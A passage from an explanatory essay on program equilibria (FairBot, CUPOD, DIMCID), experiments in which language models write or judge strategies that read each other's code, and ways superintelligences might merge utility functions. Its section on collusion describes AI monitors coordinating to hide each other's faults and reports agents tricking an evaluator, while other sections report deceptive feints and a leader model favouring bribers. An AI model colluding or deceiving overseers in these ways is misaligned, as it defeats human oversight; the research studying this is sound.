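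Yet two CUPODs with large search limits defect against each other. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument depends on which action each agent tries to prove the other will take, not on the payoffs.

More computing power can therefore make matters worse. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates with DefectBot and with other CUPODs. With a limit of a billion, it correctly defects against DefectBot. With a large enough limit, it also defects against its own copies. Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well. Such institutions might stop cooperating once they became more transparent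 to each other, so they would do better to change their policy first, from "cooperate unless we learn that they won't" to "cooperate once we know that they will".

The same paper describes designs that reason about conditions. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other forever, and CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. This sounds like reasonable self-defence, and Critch and colleagues stated that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot.

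*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) proved them wrong about that. With a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program. The logical statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true when I do not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the condition that makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

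### What the 2026 formalisation settled

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues wrote out an exact proof system for bounded programs and checked every theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They settled two of the ten problems, answered a third by construction and reduced a fourth to a question in pure logic.

The first of these was what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot produces CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had noticed this symmetry but could not rely on it, because a proof checker might treat the two words differently. In the new proof system, exchanging the words turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in both programs therefore swaps the players and reverses both actions, which is possible only if the two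 programs act differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. FairBot's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's gets 0. CUPOD cooperates only because its proof search fails, and FairBot does not find a short enough proof that the search fails.

The second result follows from the correction about DIMCID. Since DIMCID always defects, FairBot defects against it too.

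Duclaux and colleagues also built a bounded PrudentBot, but it is still unknown whether two of them cooperate. PrudentBot's second test requires that its opponent provably defect against DefectBot. A bounded PrudentBot does defect, because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. The other PrudentBot must therefore prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds no such proof. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If one does, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot; otherwise it defects against both. The stronger axioms of PA+1 solved the problem in the unbounded version, but they do not make the proof any shorter. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters, but whether the PrudentBot results do has turned out to be a hard question. The match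 between CUPOD and CIMCIC, another of the ten problems, depends on the same kind of question.

The table gives the outcomes for programs with large search limits. The grounded FairBot has no search limit, and its row assumes a small ε.

| Program | Cooperates if | Against a copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The texts are identical | Both cooperate | CliqueBot defects | Both defect |
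| FairBot | It proves that the other cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | It also proves that the other defects against DefectBot | Unknown | PrudentBot defects | Both defect |
| Grounded FairBot | A small chance comes up, or the other cooperates in simulation | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | It nearly always defects |
| CUPOD | It finds no proof that the other defects | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect |
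| DIMCID | It finds no proof that its cooperation implies the other's defection | Both defect | DIMCID defects | Both defect |

### Almost any bargain can hold

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious good outcome, so the programs above only have to reach it. Most disputes have many possible settlements, and Tennenholtz proved that program games can support nearly all of them. Any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their actions, possibly at random, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This folk theorem for program games matches the one for repeated games, except that the players meet only once and don't need to be patient.

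The proof uses an extended CliqueBot that specifies each player's agreed action and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, each takes its agreed action. If one player submits a different program, the others carry out that player's punishment, which holds the player to its minimum.

In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, the agreed program could make A cooperate 60 per cent of the time and B all the time, the same unequal deal that repetition could sustain. A could push for an agreement in which it cooperates only half the time, which would give A 2.5 and B exactly 1. B would still gain nothing by leaving, because any other program would bring it at most 1.

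In the dispute over a prize of 100, where A gets 50 from war and B gets 30, programs could enforce a split of 51 to 49 or of 69 to 31 equally well, but they do not help the players choose between them. Failing to agree on a program can also leave both players worse off. Suppose A submits the 60 per cent program and B submits one in which both always cooperate. Because the texts differ, each program punishes the other side, and both players get 1. Both wanted to cooperate, and either program would have enforced a bargain if both players had submitted it.

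A more lenient program might overlook small differences, but someone has to decide how small they must be. Oesterheld raised the case of an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. It is unclear how heavily to punish the other 5 per cent, and a player that expects leniency has a reason to defect occasionally.

Evolution might favour some equilibria over others. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which those that earned more became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every randomly initialized population ended in full cooperation. In some of them, only FairBot survived. This is mildly reassuring about whether agents would cooperate rather than fight, but it doesn't show which cooperative agreement they would reach, because none of the eight programs was built to hold out for a larger share.

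### What the model takes for granted

The theory assumes that each program reads the code its rival actually runs, which rivals would have to verify somehow. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player prefers. They proved that when each player submits a single program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

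A partial view of the other program may be enough if it cannot be faked so easily. In a further simulation, each program received only a signal about which of eight programs it faced, and it cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed if the signal removed 48 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, but not if it removed 47 per cent. When the programs required certainty, only full transparency worked. These figures depend on the eight programs used. Duclaux and colleagues were looking for ways to prevent cooperation, because AI systems that supervise each other could collude against the people relying on them.

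The model also assumes honest execution. Something has to run the programs as submitted, prevent either player from changing its program after reading the other's, and make sure that the chosen actions take place. Tennenholtz has a shared computer run the programs and assumes a heavy penalty for anyone who submits one that does not work, but does not say who imposes it. The model therefore still relies on something that performs some of the functions of a central enforcer. Simulation also requires that a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated. If it could, it might cooperate in every simulation and defect when the result counted.

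Each player must know what the others stand to gain and lose. Otherwise B may not know which actions would count as cooperation or how severe a punishment must be. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes itself as the first study of program equilibrium under private information. Its programs can also disclose information conditionally, so a player can reveal what it knows only to opponents whose programs meet its terms.

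Finally, the players have to foresee what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two bounded FairBots would do against each other, and about 95 per cent wrongly expected them to defect. Designers who expect this might never submit FairBot, even if it offers a good equilibrium. Language models now face the same task in experiments such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where they play games by submitting programs.

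## Do current AI models cooperate when they can read each other's programs?

Logicians designed FairBot and similar programs by hand. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and computer code, can now read and write such programs. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether AI agents cooperate when nobody gives them the right program.

### Can a model tell what a program will do?

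*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first measured how well models understand a strategy from its code, using a test called SPARC. The test contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library of Python programs. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The experimenters check the prediction by running the strategy.

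OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the twelve models tested, getting about 88 per cent right. Several others scored above 85 per cent when they reasoned step by step before answering. This reasoning helped weaker models most, raising Mistral Small's score from 40 to 80 per cent. Because a model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, the experimenters also replaced every name in the code with a random string, and o4-mini still scored 84 per cent.

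So models can follow the logic of a short program fairly well, but an agent that misreads one program in eight would take a large risk if it disarmed based on its reading. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The opponent in SPARC never changes, which is a bigger limitation. A strategy that cooperates with everyone except the model's own program would count as cooperative, and the test never includes the circular problem of two programs that each depend on the other.

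### What the models wrote

In the same study, copies of Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played against each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before a match, each copy could read its rival's program from the previous match, and then wrote a new program of its own. During the match, each program also received the rival's current code and could act on it.

One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The second game was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player loses 2 points whenever the rival picks up a coin of that player's colour, so cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour.

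The experimenters told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. The agents told not to deceive or exploit mostly wrote defences against the rival's last program, and sometimes copied its logic. The agents told to use deception tried to exploit their rivals most often, and only they often used feints, which are pieces of code that seem designed mainly to mislead a reader. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed defence with exploitation.

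The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and agents of every type generally earned most when paired with a cooperative agent. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

It is less clear that code reading produced the cooperation. The programs examined their rival's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the rival's past moves and can ignore its code. A rival can exploit such a program by defecting in the last round. Two tit-for-tat programs get 30 points each over ten rounds, but a rival that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects gets 32. A program that read the rival's code could detect the planned defection and refuse to cooperate. The agents did keep adapting to each other between matches, and only about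 10 per cent of their later programs showed no reaction to the rival's previous one. Much of this looks like ordinary repeated play in which the code is an unusually detailed record of how the rival behaves.

The experimenters also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both other types. These results are less encouraging than Duclaux and colleagues' simulation of hand-written programs, which always ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium among those programs, both players submitted FairBot with a probability of at least one in nine. Cooperation may be much harder to reach when agents have to invent a program like FairBot themselves.

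A parallel study, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), provides less evidence about trust. In it, o4-mini wrote programs in response to a partner's code. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three small games, but both players always received the same payoff in those games, so neither could gain by betraying the other. The agents were unstable in a harder task that involved gathering food on a grid.

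### Strategies written in plain language

Code has a poor record in this kind of game. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants submitted programs that could read each other's source code, and the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this result and replaces programs with short documents in English.

In each encounter, one player has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient or keeps it all. The player's document sets out how to decide, and the decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts only as a judge, reading both documents and applying the player's rule. Glass wrote up nine strategies and ran all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself.

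The winner was Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with it. The always-generous strategy came eighth and the always-selfish one came last. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the rule allows both copies to share or both to take. Two FairBots in this position cooperate by way of Löb's theorem, whereas the judge chose sharing only on the ground that a reciprocal strategy is cooperative in spirit. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same pairings and agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of 81 cases. That is good agreement, but rivals who relied on such a judge would be trusting a third party to interpret their treaty, which is part of what a guardian does.

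The payoffs also favour sharing. Glass assumes diminishing returns, so splitting the endowment lowers the giver's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. An agent therefore still gains if it has to share with five others to win over one more. If every unit of the endowment were worth the same, a split would create no total gain, since 30 plus 30 is only 60. That might be true for a superintelligent agent that wanted unlimited resources.

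Some cooperative strategies fought over how to enforce cooperation. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, because such generosity keeps exploitation profitable. Another, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an always-generous player. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish selfish players. But Cooperation Coalition takes from the always-generous player, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation Coalition, which takes from Chivalry in turn. Although the two strategies could read each other perfectly, they lost most of the gains from cooperation to this conflict. In Glass's simulations with strong selection, populations settled around one rule or the other, and total welfare differed by only 0.3 per cent between the two outcomes.

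All these experiments test how well models reason about a strategy they can already read. The texts are short, the experimenters state the payoffs, and the program or document that a rival reads is the one that takes effect. Trust between two AI systems is harder to establish because their behaviour comes from neural networks, which nobody can read like a Python script. The Kimi-K2 agents saw each other's programs but not the network that wrote them and would write the next ones.

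### When each side knows only a little

Real rivals would probably have some evidence about each other but not a complete view. Duclaux and colleagues imitated this situation by giving partial signals to eight hand-written programs. No language models took part as players. In one version the signal reflected how similarly the programs behaved, and in the other how similar their code was.

More transparency generally brought more cooperation, with an abrupt change at a threshold that depended on the type of signal and how cautious the programs were. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure of facing a program they would cooperate with, the signal about behaviour had to remove 48 per cent of the uncertainty for full cooperation to be an equilibrium. When they had to be only 50 per cent sure, the signal about behaviour had to remove 14 per cent, and the signal about code only 7 per cent. Simulated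 populations always reached full cooperation at or above the threshold and never below it.

The low figures are encouraging for rivals who cannot inspect everything, but here all possible opponents were known in advance. The single sharp threshold also depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but the transition is less clear-cut.

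Language models also respond to partial evidence that the other player is similar to them, though not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was. They collected ten decisions from each model at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models defected at 0 per cent, switched completely to cooperation by somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and cooperated fully at 100 per cent.

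The reasoning behind the switch is that a similar agent will probably make the same choice. In the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Suppose that if A changed from cooperating to defecting, B would do the same with probability b. A would then expect 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b exceeds 1/2. Decision theorists dispute this argument because A's choice does not cause B's. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected at every level of similarity.

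The models were poor at judging whether the score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models in that test recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Anyone able to forge a score could exploit this. A program that proves its opponent will cooperate is much better protected, because its evidence is about what the opponent will do.

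Making past conduct public can leave a group worse off. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games in which five AI agents could contribute to a shared pool. One agent led the group and acted as a small-scale central enforcer, able to fine the others, who could offer it bribes. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the leader, it imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered bribes, even when its instructions put the group's earnings first. Publishing everyone's contributions, bribes and fines had mixed effects on cooperation. When one agent always contributed nothing and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication significantly reduced the group's earnings. The other members could see the problem but couldn't replace the leader. Programs that can read each other's code, by contrast, can respond to a planned betrayal before it happens.

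### Why cooperation can be collusion

Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation in their simulations as a warning, because developers increasingly use AI systems to check each other. In a method called debate, for example, two systems argue against each other. This works only if each system points out the other's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as coordination on an outcome that suits the agents' own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement.

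Suppose agents A and B each know of a fault that the other is hiding, and their developers reward reports. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means staying silent and "defect" means reporting. Each agent does better by reporting, regardless of what the other does, so both faults come to light. But if each can verify that the other will stay silent in return for its own silence, both faults may stay hidden. A FairBot would help these agents hide their faults just as well as it would help two rivals avoid a war.

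Nobody has yet shown language models colluding by reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues expect the effect of transparency to carry over to the most advanced models, but they acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and neural networks. They also point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This suggests that agents may collude without a formal way to verify each other, so restricting what they can read would be only a partial defence.

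The same danger applies to agents that represent rival groups of people. Agents that can verify each other's promises can make peace on their groups' behalf, but they could also agree on something that suits them both and harms the people they represent. Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what AI agents can learn about each other to prevent collusion. Groups that wanted their agents to enforce a treaty by reading each other's code would have to lift those limits.

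## How can two utility functions be merged into one?

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate, but they remain two agents with separate goals, and each has to keep checking the other. A merger would leave a single agent with no partner to betray. The blogger Scott Alexander described such a merger, called a values handshake, in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay about deals between superintelligences. He published it on April Fools' Day, but Issawiki's page on the essay accepts its account of values handshakes as basically accurate.

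In Alexander's example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know that the paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. They avoid the cost of weapons, the risk that war leaves the winner too weak to resist a third party, and anything the loser might do to spoil the victory. Alexander also thinks a merger would be better than a treaty that gives each side part of the universe, because a merged agent could put every resource to its best use without trading.

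Wei Dai had proposed much the same thing on a mailing list. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on new ones, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. AIs could avoid this by building a joint successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

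However, a "60–40 mix" can refer to very different bargains. It could mean that paperclips get 60 per cent of the resources, that the paperclip maker has a 60 per cent chance of getting everything, or that its utility function has a weight of 0.6 in the merged one.

### Why the merged function is a sum

The usual reason for adding utility functions together is a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. In its common modern form, the theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

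1. Each party chooses between gambles by their expected utility, and all parties use the same probabilities.
2. The merged agent also maximises expected utility, with those same probabilities.
3. The merged agent respects unanimity. If every party is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged agent. If at least one party prefers a gamble and none prefers the alternative, the merged agent prefers it too.

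It follows that the merged utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' own. For two parties, this is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where both weights are positive. One can also add a constant, but this affects no choice.

To see why, suppose one outcome is worth 10 to the paperclip maker and 0 to the thumbtack maker, written (10, 0), and another is worth (0, 10). A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5 for each party. Suppose a third outcome is worth (5, 5). Both parties are indifferent between this outcome and the toss, so the merged agent must be indifferent too. An agent that maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of its values for (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the merged agent must value (5, 5) at that average too. The same argument works for other outcomes and other odds, and only a weighted sum satisfies all the resulting conditions.

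The merged agent therefore can't value fairness as a separate goal. With equal weights, it is indifferent between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Parties that want it to prefer the equal outcome for its own sake have to give up one of the premises, most plausibly the second.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses geometry to show that every efficient bargain, meaning one where neither party can gain unless the other loses, maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Each plan the machine could follow gives a pair of expected utilities, which can be plotted as a point. The argument assumes that the machine can choose between plans at random, so the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. A straight line can then touch the shape at any efficient point without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights for which that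 point is best. This result does not determine which bargain the parties should choose. Critch notes that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient.

Philosophers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the standard objection that the utility numbers may have nothing to do with wellbeing. This objection matters less to two rivals who want a treaty rather than a moral theory, but they still have to decide which utility numbers to add.

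### Weights are not shares

Let x be the fraction of all resources that goes to paperclips, and suppose each maker's utility is simply the fraction it gets. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is highest at x = 1, so the whole universe becomes paperclips. Each unit of resources adds 0.6 to the total as paperclips and only 0.4 as thumbtacks, however many paperclips there already are. The thumbtack maker would never agree to that outcome, because it had a 40 per cent chance of winning a war.

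The result changes if each maker values additional resources less the more it already has. Suppose each maker's utility is the logarithm of its fraction. The merged agent then maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x). At the best division, the gain from shifting a little more to paperclips equals the loss to thumbtacks, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x). This gives x = 0.6, so with these utilities the shares match the weights. The table also includes an intermediate case, where utility is the square root of the fraction.

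| Utility of having a fraction x | Share for paperclips | Share for paperclips after doubling the thumbtack maker's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0% |
| √x | 69% | 36% |
| ln x | 60% | 43% |

The weights in a merged utility function are easy to confuse with shares of resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser and adds up their values in proportion to power. Tomasik takes this to mean that two thirds of resources go to paperclips and one third to staples. That may well be a reasonable compromise, but an agent that maximised twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples would make only paperclips if both required the same resources.

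Another problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that a utility function has no natural unit. If the thumbtack maker doubles all its utilities, it still makes the same choices. But the linear sum becomes 0.6x + 0.8(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0, so everything becomes thumbtacks. A weight of 0.6 means nothing until the parties agree on a common scale, so *Gains from trade*, a blog post about bargaining between very unequal agents, recommends fixing one before adding the functions.

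One simple scale gives each party 0 for losing everything and 1 for winning everything. This is a convention that doesn't measure how much each party cares, so it treats an agent that cares desperately about the result the same as one that is barely interested. It also gives both sides a reason to lie, and Critch notes that they may exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Weighting each side by its number of members would create a different problem. Issawiki points out that entities that multiply quickly would get a larger say.

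### Tossing a coin first

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives a case in which no choice of weights would persuade both sides to merge. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

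Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a merged agent that gives their goals equal weight. If the agent could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 or the staple goal with probability 0.94, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI can work this out in advance, so it refuses to merge. Changing the weights might reverse the choice, but then the paperclip AI would refuse.

The obvious solution is to toss a coin and then build an agent that pursues the winner's goal. The toss must happen before the merger, because an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble to the better of its two possible outcomes. Dai saw the example as a sign that standard decision theory, which describes individuals, may not suit agents that act for groups.

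As in Powell's account of war, the lottery works only if the loser cannot back out. It also wastes value if the parties dislike risk. With square-root utilities, a 60–40 lottery over the whole universe is worth 0.6 to one maker and 0.4 to the other, while a guaranteed 60–40 division is worth 0.77 and 0.63.

Some agents would prefer the lottery. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give it only a quarter of the maximum value, so it would rather have a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

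When utilities are linear and have exactly equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, so a trivial difference in cost could decide who gets everything. Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly to give them diminishing returns, which would let the parties aim for one particular division.

### When merging beats dividing the resources

Two rivals who could divide the universe may still do better by merging. Suppose one unit of resources can produce utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) or, if the two sides combine their designs, (7, 7). If each party takes half and uses it for its own purposes, they get (5, 5). A merged agent with equal weights compares totals of 10, 10 and 14, and chooses (7, 7). It chooses the combined design as long as neither party's weight exceeds 0.7. If one party's weight were 0.75, the agent would give that party everything.

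The parties could also keep their halves and promise each other to put them to mixed use. Each half would yield 3.5 to each party, but a party that secretly used its half for itself would get 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, leaving the other with 3.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a party gets 8.5 for cheating alone, 7 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. A merger removes the temptation to cheat because no separate party remains to hold a half.

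Mixed uses of this kind are plausible. Tomasik gives the example of staples designed with room for paperclips inside them. Parties can also gain from compromise when they need different resources. A paperclip maker wants planets rich in iron and carbon, while an agent that runs simulations of happy lives mainly wants stars for energy. But Tomasik acknowledges that if two risk-neutral parties want the same resources for purposes that cannot be combined, compromise only saves them what they would lose by fighting.

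The human case is more promising. Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first advanced AI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

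But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Lifelike robots or simulations that do not suffer might replace some of the remaining animals. Tomasik supposes that both sides would rate this compromise at about 60. The number is invented, but the reasoning holds whenever each side can give up what matters least to it and most to the other.

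Now suppose the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that if a compromise gives the welfarists u, the most it can give the ecologists is 100 − u²/100. If the merged agent weights the two sides by strength, at 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted sum is highest at u = 12.5, which is less than the 20 the welfarists would expect from fighting. They would refuse to merge, even though many compromises would leave both sides better off.

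The Nash bargaining solution avoids this. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a bargain, here 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. It then selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over that point. Here the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89, so both gain. The parties can still build an agent that maximises a weighted sum, because it will choose this outcome if the weights are 0.4 for the welfarists and 0.6 for the ecologists. The welfarists therefore need twice the weight they would get based on strength alone.

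The Nash product also removes the problem of units. If one party doubles all its utilities, every product doubles, so the same outcome still has the largest product. *Gains from trade* objects that a product of utilities makes no intrinsic sense. That would be a serious fault if the product defined what the merged agent should value, but it seems less serious if the product is only used to choose weights. Other bargaining rules exist, and which one the parties would accept depends partly on their strength and the threats they can make.

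Philosophers face the same arithmetic when one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor who is 60 per cent confident in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent confident in one that favours future generations. Suppose each theory values a dollar to its preferred cause five times as highly as a dollar to the other. If h per cent goes to global health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8h, so the donor should give everything to global health. Lloyd finds a 60–40 split more plausible.

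Nash bargaining that weights each theory by the donor's confidence in it can produce a 60–40 split if the values are linear and the disagreement point is a 60–40 lottery. But it often fails to if one theory is risk-averse. Suppose the value of giving to global health rises with the square root of its share. A guaranteed 36 per cent is then as good as a 60 per cent chance of everything, since √0.36 = 0.6, so bargaining will leave global health with between 36 and 60 per cent. Two rivals who wanted a particular division of the universe would have to specify it, because neither fixed weights nor the Nash product will reliably produce it.

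### When the parties believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Two AIs that started with different priors (the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence) might still use different probabilities after sharing all their evidence. In *trade or merge?*, Dai suggested averaging the priors as well as the utility functions, but gave a counterexample less than two months later.

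If two AIs merge by averaging their priors, the merged agent can turn down a gamble that each of them would take. Suppose two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. An agent with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of about 0.45, so an attempt would be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs know this in advance, so both refuse to merge.

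The difficulty is general. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that a group that combines its members' beliefs separately from their values cannot always respect their unanimous preferences, unless it lets one member dictate. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that combining beliefs and values together does not solve the problem. If the members' beliefs and values are both diverse enough, a group that maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities can respect unanimity only by following one member, or cannot respect it at all, depending on how strictly one defines unanimity.

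Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep unanimity but drop the single set of probabilities. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each rates a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. An equal division gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

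No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds, it always gives the whole cake to Alice, and below one third, to Bob. Critch and Russell proved that an efficient machine must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed.

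For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. A second event with the same probabilities makes them about 0.94 and 0.06, and after ten such events A outweighs B by about a million to one. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, so the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

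A rational agent uses the same calculation to update its confidence in two theories, but here it changes how much each party's values count. A group that makes bad predictions loses influence over the machine's goals, although a mistake about the colour of a cake has no bearing on the merit of anyone's values. The parties accept this in advance because each expects to gain influence. Before the event above, A and B each expect their own weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.68.

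Alice and Bob's beliefs cannot both be right. In the cake example, someone who thought red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 to each person, well below the 20 from cutting the cake in half. An agent with averaged priors would therefore refuse the bet. Refusing may be wiser, but Alice and Bob would not choose to build such an agent, since each expects more from the bet. If the purpose is to get rivals to sign, the case for shifting weights is stronger. The drawback, as Critch and Russell note, is that the contract depends on the parties' willingness to uphold it after the bets have been settled.

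Instead of averaging the parties' beliefs, one can multiply their probabilities for each outcome, raising each probability to a power set by that party's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that this method can make every party strictly better off when there are at least three possible outcomes, whereas averaging never can. They measure a party's welfare by a logarithmic score on the outcomes, so the result does not directly cover parties that care about things like paperclips or cake.

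Tomasik expects differences in belief to shrink, because rational agents should treat each other's beliefs as evidence and move towards a common view. Critch's rule is for disagreements that remain after agents have shared what they know. If Bob has seen things that Alice has not, Alice will first want to learn them, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return. Finding an efficient way to trade information for influence remains an open problem.

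### What if the agents have no utility function?

The 2023 post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. On this view, imagining that AIs will merge their utility functions is no more helpful than imagining that humans will.

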